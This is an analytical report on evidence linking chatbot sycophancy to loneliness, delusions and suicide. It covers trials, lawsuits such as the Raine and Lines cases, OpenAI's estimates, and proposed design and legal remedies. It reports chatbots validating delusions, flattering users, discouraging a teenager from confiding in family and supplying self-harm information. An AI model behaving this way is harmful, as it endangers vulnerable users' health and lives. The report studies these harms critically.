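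Results on loneliness depend on when researchers measure it and what they compare the chatbot with. In a week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely right after talking to a chatbot than just before. Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. In a two-week experiment with 296 new students at the University of British Columbia, some texted another student each day, some talked to a supportive chatbot and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The drop was about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

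*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games. Among its 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The findings are compatible if a conversation relieves loneliness briefly without changing how lonely someone is from week to week.

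The longest follow-up, a survey rather than an experiment, is less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the 63% missing from the follow-up, but people who stay with a chatbot for a year may differ from those who leave in ways the survey did not capture.

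### Harms that trials can and cannot detect

Experiments have mostly found short-term changes in judgement and intention. After a flattering conversation, people are surer that they were right and less willing to make amends than after a critical one. Warm chatbots also create some attachment within a month. No trial has shown that flattery ends relationships, makes people lonelier for years, or causes delusions or suicide.

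That is weak evidence of safety, because trials of this size would probably miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial in which 1,000 people used it would have a 37% chance of including no cases. One or two cases would not stand out from the crises that happen in any large group. Researchers also keep sessions short and watch for distress, which makes severe harm less likely than in ordinary use. Yet harm to just one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would affect about 120,000 people.

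## Suicides, delusions and the question of cause

Trials are too small to study suicide and psychosis, so most of the evidence comes from people who have already been through a crisis. Lawyers, doctors, journalists and support groups have collected their accounts, which often document what the chatbot wrote. It is much harder to tell from them what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

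### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT in 2024 for schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he started talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its final messages, gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the company was responsible for his death.

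OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The company added in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters missed some content because the software underestimated how serious the content was. By November, OpenAI was blaming the death on "misuse" of its technology, according to the title of a Guardian report cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026).

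The design faults at issue are safeguards that worked only some of the time and replies that encouraged secrecy. The unreliable safeguards may have nothing to do with engagement, since a company that wanted long conversations would still have good reason to want its safeguards to work. The replies encouraging secrecy fit the engagement argument better, because they left the chatbot as the person's main confidant, but a model trained to agree with users might produce such replies without anyone intending it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report why Adam had begun to think about suicide, so their account gives no way to separate the chatbot's influence from whatever was already troubling him.

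### Michael Lines

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that GPT-4o confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged his wish to die.

Lines had used ChatGPT since August 2023, at first once or twice a month for things like meal plans and powerlifting. According to the complaint, he told GPT-4o on 1 March 2025 that he believed he was the "son of man" but worried that this was "a crazy delusion". It replied that he was describing "a powerful spiritual awakening". Over the next few weeks it allegedly wrote to him as Jesus and assured him that he was not deluded. When he objected that this was "GPT manipulation", it tried to convince him that it was real.

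Lines's lawyers blame flattery, human-like language, the memory feature and the questions at the end of replies. The transcript supports the complaint about flattery best, because Lines repeatedly voiced doubts and the chatbot argued against them. The case against memory is less clear, because he had told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, and a better-designed system could have used that information to recognise a manic episode.

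The complaint also describes other possible causes. Lines suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2013, and doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024. On 10 February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, almost three weeks before the first delusional exchange that his lawyers quote. The complaint also cites research finding that religious delusions occur in 15% to 33% of manic episodes in people with bipolar disorder.

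But the lawyers say that his conversations had already turned to religion before the flight, and that before March he had never had such an intense episode or thought of suicide. They don't quote those earlier conversations, which might have shown whether ChatGPT introduced the religious ideas or followed his lead. On the evidence in the complaint, the chatbot more plausibly worsened the episode than started it. The HH update played no part in the attempt, because OpenAI released it about four weeks later.

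### Case reports and counts

Psychiatrists' case reports contain less about the chatbot than a legal complaint does, but more about the patient's health. They often describe several possible causes:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They consider it one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.
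- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, cold symptoms and a week of total insomnia.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. It may have hindered his recovery, but it can't have caused an illness that was already there.

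Journalists have found many more cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the New York Times later heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One psychologist had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist said the same of two of the roughly 30 people charged with violent felonies whom she had evaluated.

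The largest published collection of reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports the group had gathered through its website, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of these, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described suicides. The most common theme among the delusions was that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that flattery might explain this, since a flattering chatbot would more readily encourage people to believe in their own greatness than to believe they were being persecuted.

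The reports were often brief, nobody verified them, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. The collections may also include some of the same people, so adding their counts together would be a mistake. The study of delusional spirals, for example, used chat logs from the Human Line Project and from people already featured in the press.

Those logs do show how ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, responded to people in danger. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* identified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. These rates come from the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, so they don't apply to users in general.

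### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can search far more conversations than any outside researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated what percentage of users show signs of distress in a given week. The table applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then and the 1.2 billion it has now.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
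|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the number of people affected. The complaint in the Lines case gives 0.07% of 800 million as about 800,000 people, but the correct figure is 560,000.

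These are numbers of people who showed signs of distress, whatever the reason, so they do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. They would be above zero even if it had never harmed anyone.

OpenAI also warns that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 users actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all 10 but wrongly flags 60 of the other 99,990 will produce a rate of 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's, although six of every seven flags are false alarms. Missed cases would instead lower the estimate. OpenAI did not publish the error rates that outsiders would need to correct its estimates.

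### Why cases accumulate even without a cause

Any product with a billion users will have many users who die by suicide or develop psychosis. An example with invented figures shows how many cases could arise by coincidence. Suppose that:

- 800 million people use a chatbot
- 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without it
- one in ten of those who die mentions suicidal thoughts to the chatbot first
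- lawyers or reporters learn of one in every hundred such conversations

If the chatbot has no effect on anyone, 80,000 users die that year, 8,000 of them leave behind conversations about suicide, and the public hears of 80. If the chatbot raises everyone's risk by 1%, 800 more people die, and if it lowers the risk by 1%, 800 fewer die. The public would hear of about 80 cases in all three situations, so the number of known cases would be almost useless for judging the chatbot's effect.

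Distressed people may also use chatbots more heavily, which would make coincidences more common. Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Those whose answers suggested a raised risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried AI. But among people who had tried it, 22.0% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest. The higher-risk group also had about three times the odds of regarding it as a therapist. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether risk led to heavy use or heavy use increased the symptoms, either of which would produce a link between chatbots and psychosis.

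The known cases are also a skewed sample. People who feel harmed contact lawyers and support groups, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. Someone who calls a hotline because ChatGPT suggested it, and then recovers, has no reason to sue and will probably never be counted. Aarhus University's *New research* does report that some patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

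Coincidence can explain why a person who died had been using ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT discouraged that person from confiding in relatives. That reply is evidence of a fault in the product, whatever the base rate of suicide. It is uncertain whether a better reply would have prevented the death. A chatbot that prevents more deaths than it causes could still be to blame for a particular death, so evidence of an average benefit would not settle an individual case.

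### Dose and timing

If chatbots contribute to delusions, harm should follow heavy use, and the user's beliefs should grow more extreme as the chatbot supports them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes this pattern in a minority of users, who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single turning point. In Morrin's collection, the median length of use was 12 months among the people for whom it was known.

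But mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so a sudden increase in messages may be an early symptom. The order of events in a transcript is better evidence of cause. A chatbot that suggests a new delusion to someone who then adopts it has probably contributed, whereas one that repeats what the person already believes may have changed little. The strongest evidence in the Lines complaint is the exchanges in which he doubted the belief and ChatGPT defended it, because he was moving away from the delusion at the time.

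Dates across many cases provide a rougher test. Most of the crises with known dates in Morrin's collection began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on memories of past chats and admitted that GPT-4o had become too sycophantic. They also acknowledge that growing use could explain the cluster. The Human Line Project opened its survey in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report a recent crisis than an old one.

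### Differences between models

Comparing models on the same messages removes differences between users. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge how GPT-4o and the October 2025 version of GPT-5 replied in difficult conversations. The newer model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about severe mental illness, 52% fewer about suicide and 42% fewer to people who seemed emotionally reliant on it. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. In outside research, *DelusionEval* (2026) also found large differences in delusion-linked behaviour, both between developers' models and between versions of one developer's models.

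This is good evidence for the design claim, since a chatbot built differently responds differently to the same person. Lines had a similar experience in October 2025, when he asked to speak to God and ChatGPT replied that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being". His lawyers argue that OpenAI could therefore have prevented the earlier replies. By then, however, OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so the October reply may not have come from GPT-4o. It shows that a safer reply was possible in October, but not how easily OpenAI could have provided one in March.

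The complaint overstates what OpenAI's test results show. It cites a finding that a model complied with the desired behaviour only 27% of the time as evidence that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of critical conversations about mental health. The 27% figure is for an earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI also chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the result does not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

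Better replies in tests should mean fewer people harmed, but nobody has measured whether harm fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

### People with no known history of illness

Cases among previously healthy people weaken the argument that chatbots merely attract those who are already ill. Morrin and colleagues found a suspected first mental illness in 44.9% of reports and an earlier mental illness in 32.4%. The second figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. An earlier diagnosis appeared in 8.9% of their reports, compared with 54.7% of the reports people made about themselves.

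Medical records are more reliable on this point. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people with psychotic disorders whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. Although 17 were in their first psychotic episode, 25 of the 28 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three.

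Three cases are too few to establish that chatbots can cause psychosis in healthy people. Psychotic illness often begins between the late teens and the mid-twenties, so some people will have a first episode while using a popular chatbot, whatever it writes. But developers can't treat vulnerable users as rare exceptions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Even 5% of ChatGPT's current weekly users would be 60 million people.

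### Evidence from whole populations

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), an August report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, reviewed the research on chatbots and emotional harm. It found "little scientific evidence supporting generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between design features and such harm. Most studies are small or short, chatbots change faster than researchers can study them, and many other things affect a person's mental health. The commission still thought the correlations and the severity of individual cases justified legislation.

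The Vanderbilt study appeared two months later and covers far more people, but it does not fill the gap. Its 28 patients were 0.013% of the 215,712 who had received mental health care. Aarhus University reports that researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38, or about 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. The Danish team counted suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions, which may partly explain the higher rate.

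Both studies could include only cases that clinicians had written down, and many clinicians never ask about chatbots. The Danish team's leader calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg". Neither study can show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues write that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures measure different things. Their rate is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, describe a harmful effect of AI. OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users who show possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause. Bergson and colleagues also report that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The months after the release made up about 57% of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so a rise in cases was likely even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous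 than earlier models.

Surveys produce much higher numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on how the teenagers remembered and interpreted the replies. Estimates range from about one in 7,700 psychiatric patients to one in seven teenagers, depending on whom researchers study and what they count.

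### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence in an individual case would be the complete chat log and medical records from before and after the crisis. In the Lines case, the conversations from the weeks before the February flight matter most, because they could show whether ChatGPT was encouraging religious delusions before his manic episode.

An A/B test could measure the effect of design on users in general. If one version raised the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, a test would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could run such a trial, but OpenAI could with less than 1% of its users. It would have to check that its detector worked equally well on both versions, and stop the test early if either version appeared dangerous.

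Conversations can show signs of harm, but they can't confirm a diagnosis or a death. With users' consent and strict privacy protections, independent researchers could link records of which chatbot version people used to hospital admissions and death records. They could also count people who got better, who rarely appear in lawsuits or support groups. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends a more modest start: that companies share anonymised reports of harm and of borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. Such reports could reveal warning signs, but without similar data on users who came to no harm, researchers could not tell how much of the risk comes from the chatbot.

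## Changing the design and what it costs

Outside pressure can work only if a safer design is possible. OpenAI's published results suggest that the company can greatly reduce flattery and dangerous replies when it trains its models to avoid them. They also show that a later version can lose some of the gains, and OpenAI did most of the measuring itself.

### Penalising flattery in training

OpenAI first responded to the April 2025 update by changing GPT-4o's system prompt. This is quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the next model, says that such instructions affect replies less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

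The sycophancy score on a fixed set of test messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

This is good evidence that a developer can cut sycophancy in a product people use. The A/B results matter most because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI calls them preliminary. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that graders detect while keeping subtler kinds. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the new reward.

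Developers could also give users' ratings less weight. In the earlier example with two scores, cutting the weight of user feedback from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced agreement from 73% to 27%. OpenAI's figures don't isolate the effect of this change, and the company still uses some approval data. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which model answers each message, and OpenAI trains it partly on which responses users prefer. Dropping ratings entirely would also discard users' reports of wrong or useless answers.

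### Safer replies to people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version on difficult conversations. The table shows the share of each version's replies that followed OpenAI's safety rules.

| Subject of the conversation | August 2025 | October 2025 |
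|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because its existing models handled them badly. That choice favours the new version, since the tests cover the old models' known weaknesses but not any that the update introduced.

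Other measurements show smaller improvements. OpenAI put the overall reduction in inadequate replies at 65% to 80%. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% in tests on suicide, so failures fell by about 61%. The clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found reductions of only 39% to 52%. Their figures deserve more weight than an automated grader's, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians.

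The October model was also slightly less reliable on facts. On a test of about 4,000 short questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI does not link this to the safety training.

### Long conversations and release decisions

Tests of a single reply can miss failures that develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour. OpenAI checks every reply in the conversation instead of only the last. The company adopted this test partly because its models had come close to perfect scores on older ones.

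OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, gives these results for the share of safe replies:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
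| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The percentages are per reply, so they make long conversations look safer than they are. Sol's mental health score implies that 1.9% of replies are unsafe. If each reply carried that risk independently, about a third of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that share.

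In the simulated test, Sol's share of unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9% between June and August. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model because its live tests had not shown an increase in undesirable replies. It had also let good A/B results outweigh a warning in April 2025. This time, however, the live tests measured unsafe replies as well as what users liked, and the product has safeguards that the simulated test leaves out. The decision may therefore have been sound, but OpenAI published no figures from the live tests that would let outsiders judge it.

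Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has included mental health and emotional reliance in its safety review before each release. The August decision shows that a worse score does not automatically stop a launch. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced tests a model must pass before most staff can use it, to check that the model stays within its permitted limits. A similar rule for sycophancy would be practical if OpenAI fixed the passing score in advance. The August report on ChatGPT's default models has no sycophancy score, so it can't show whether the reduction in sycophancy achieved with GPT-5 has lasted.

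### Comparing the leading models

In its reports, OpenAI compares its models only with its own earlier ones, and it warns that the scores may not be comparable from one report to the next. Customers who want the least sycophantic chatbot need results from the same test on several companies' products.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) provides one for a narrow task. The study collected 3,000 diagnostic answers from five chatbots, with a neutral prompt, a misleading cue or a cue that appeared to come from an authority. Results for four of them were:

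| Chatbot | Correct with neutral prompt | With misleading cue | With authoritative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |

Gemini was the most accurate with a neutral prompt but lost the most accuracy when the cue sounded authoritative, so accuracy and resistance to pressure are separate qualities. Each figure rests on only 200 answers, so small differences between chatbots may be due to chance. Performance on dental diagnosis is also weak evidence of whether a chatbot would take a user's side in a quarrel or confirm a delusion.

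### Memory, breaks and handovers

Developers can also change the system around the model. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that courts could limit how a chatbot stores and uses memories within and across conversations, but it reports no measured benefit for chatbot users.

Memory can also protect people. GPT-6 Astra can use what OpenAI calls "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. A ban on memory could remove this protection. A narrower rule might let a chatbot keep warning signs but stop it from carrying a delusion into the next conversation.

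ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long use, but OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no measured effect for these reminders, and someone absorbed in a conversation can ignore them. *Position* proposes a more gradual response. The chatbot would watch for signs such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It would then slow the conversation and describe the pattern to the user, and suggest outside help if the signs continued. Starting gently makes sense because most people whom a detector flags may be well, and wrongly handing someone over to a human counsellor would be more intrusive and expensive.

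### Warmth and accuracy

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone by itself did not change people's judgement. But training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained GPT-4o and four publicly downloadable models on 1,617 real conversations, in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same facts. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

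| What the user added to the question | Increase in the warm models' error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the subject, so an increase of 7.4 points is substantial. The average increase ranged from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages and seems to describe particular models and conditions.

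To check whether retraining itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left an effect of 7 points. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

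Asking a model in its system prompt to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. The experiment used models from 2024 and a simple form of training, and large companies may be able to avoid the trade-off. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They did not test either method.

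### Coldness and needless disagreement

Reducing sycophancy too much can also make a chatbot dispute correct claims. Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 80 are right. One chatbot accepts all the correct claims and half of the 20 false ones, so it judges 90 correctly. Another rejects every false claim but also disputes 15 correct ones, so it judges only 85 correctly. A test that counts only agreement with false claims would give the second chatbot a perfect score. Developers therefore also need to measure how often chatbots dispute correct claims, but OpenAI did not report this alongside GPT-5's sycophancy scores.

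A model can become safer without becoming preachier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needlessly judgmental caveats.

The commercial cost may be harder to avoid, since some users found GPT-5 cold and people in experiments preferred flattering chatbots. But a short A/B test would probably exaggerate this cost, because the appeal of warm chatbots faded during the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company that compares versions over a weekend could reject a chatbot that is less eager to please, even though users would come to like it almost as much.

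### Why well-being is a difficult target

A thumbs-up applies to one reply, but a person's well-being a month later depends on hundreds of replies and everything else in their life. This makes it hard to work out which replies to reward, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. *Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals. Each reassuring reply may be reasonable, but weeks of reassurance can delay an honest assessment of the relationship.

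The paper describes three possible rewards:

- Developers could score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping users see another person's perspective. This is cheap, but researchers would have to check that the scores predict better outcomes.
- They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. This gives earlier feedback, but someone must still decide what a good outcome is.
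- They could compare whole conversations by how much users later regret them. This is the most direct method and the most expensive, because it requires following people over time.

*Position* proposes these methods but doesn't report results from a chatbot trained with them. Companies could use well-being to choose between finished versions sooner than they could train on it, because choosing requires only an average for each version. A test would need about 6,300 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations on a life-satisfaction survey. OpenAI has enough users for this, but people in crisis and people who have stopped using the chatbot may be less likely to answer.

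Critics object that tracking people's lives invites surveillance, and that companies should not decide what is good for their customers. *Position* therefore proposes an optional mode with voluntary follow-up surveys. Users would choose between a chatbot that carries out requests, one that thinks with them and one that challenges them, and they could always overrule it. Leaving these choices to users answers much of the criticism but limits the benefit, because the people most at risk from flattery probably won't choose to be challenged, and someone in a delusional episode may switch the mode off.

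Legal risk also discourages companies from measuring harm. Chapman and colleagues write that technology companies are cutting research into harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence. A lawsuit can therefore push a company to fix its product while discouraging it from finding out what is wrong. To counter this, Chapman and colleagues propose that courts require companies to measure harm.

### Remedies that outsiders could verify

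Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) lists 17 measures, from naming a responsible executive to recalling chatbots. It criticises OpenAI for choosing its own safety measures and publishing them irregularly. Chapman and colleagues wrote for courts and based their proposals on nearly 100 earlier remedies in technology, tobacco, opioid and other cases. Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations behind their report, represents people suing chatbot makers, so it has an interest in strong remedies.

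A remedy is easier to enforce if an outsider can tell whether the company has complied. The proposals vary widely on this point:

| Proposed remedy | Source | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give minors a default version without human-like features | Chapman and colleagues | Yes, with test accounts, if the order lists the features |
| Ban replies that prolong use through emotional manipulation | Chapman and colleagues | Partly, by repeating tests such as the goodbye experiment, if the order defines manipulation |
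| Stop rewarding staff for usage goals linked to the harm | Chapman and colleagues | Yes, with access to targets and pay records |
| Publish experiments comparing short and long memory | Georgetown Law | Yes, if the company also releases its methods and data |
| Respond to high-risk outputs within 24 hours | Georgetown Law | Partly, because someone must define a high-risk output |
| Separate revenue decisions from safety decisions | Georgetown Law | Hardly, because the same executives can influence both |
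| Recall a chatbot if the company can't stem dangerous sycophancy | Georgetown Law | Not without a threshold for when a recall is due |

The rule on pay is among the most promising because it targets the motive without dictating the design. It also has a precedent in settlements where opioid makers including Janssen and Teva agreed to stop tying pay to sales volume. But the rule would not stop flattery that arises by accident in training, so a court would need to combine it with tests of the chatbot's behaviour.

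Chapman and colleagues also want companies to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare that group with everyone else. This could reveal slow effects that ordinary A/B tests miss. For chatbots, it would mean keeping some people on an old model that may be less safe. Giving that group urgent safety fixes would protect them but make the comparison less clear. An independent monitor could decide which fixes to allow and check the company's results against surveys that the company doesn't control.

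Chapman and colleagues leave out two common remedies. They reject measures that rely mainly on users' consent, because people stop reading frequent requests. They also don't generally recommend staff training, because it has not been shown to improve design. A court could easily verify that employees had attended a course, but attendance wouldn't show whether the chatbot had stopped flattering people.

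## Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Courts can impose remedies like these only after someone sues. But a company that expects to lose money in court may redesign its product earlier, and this is how liability is supposed to prevent harm.

### The deterrence calculation

A company that cares only about profit will redesign its chatbot when

n × (p × A + L) + R > C

Here n is the number of lawsuits the redesign would prevent, p is the chance of losing each one, A is the average award, L is the legal cost per suit, R is the damage to the company's reputation and C is the profit it would lose by redesigning. Lawsuits over past injuries don't count toward n, because the company has to answer them whether or not it redesigns.

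Suppose a redesign would cost a company $70 million in profit and prevent 20 lawsuits. Each suit has a 30% chance of a $10 million award and costs $1 million to defend, and publicity from the suits costs $10 million in total. The table shows how the company's decision changes with delay, settlement and doubts about causation. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Awards or settlements | Legal costs | Reputation | Total | Decision |
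|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt trials | $60m | $20m | $10m | $90m | Redesign |
| Awards come five years later | $37m | $20m | $10m | $67m | Keep the design |
| Company settles each case quietly for $2m | $40m | $10m | $5m | $55m | Keep the design |
| Causation is hard to prove, so the chance of losing is 10% | $20m | $20m | $10m | $50m | Keep the design |

Delay helps the company because it can invest the money in the meantime. At a 10% annual return, $37 million today grows to about $60 million in five years. Settling also helps the company because a family that needs money now may accept less than its case is worth, and a private agreement attracts less attention than a trial.

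The effect of uncertain causation can be even larger than in the table. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's users would die by suicide in a year anyway, and that its flattery raises the number to 150. Flattery is responsible for a third of the deaths. If the families had only these statistics, each could show only a one-in-three chance that flattery caused the death, so they would all lose and the company would pay nothing. A family therefore needs evidence about the individual, such as a transcript in which the chatbot talks someone out of seeking help.

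Lawsuits may give chatbot makers no reason to prevent some injuries. A federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for product liability, according to an article on Mondaq. Under that rule, a chatbot maker would owe nothing for emotional dependence or a damaged friendship.

Redesigning a popular chatbot can also cost its maker a lot of revenue. ChatGPT's ads are earning at a rate of $3 billion a year, so a redesign that cut ad sales by 1% would cost OpenAI $30 million a year.

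### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far concerns Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case (ABC7 News, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025). The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective.

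At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI was defective or caused the death.

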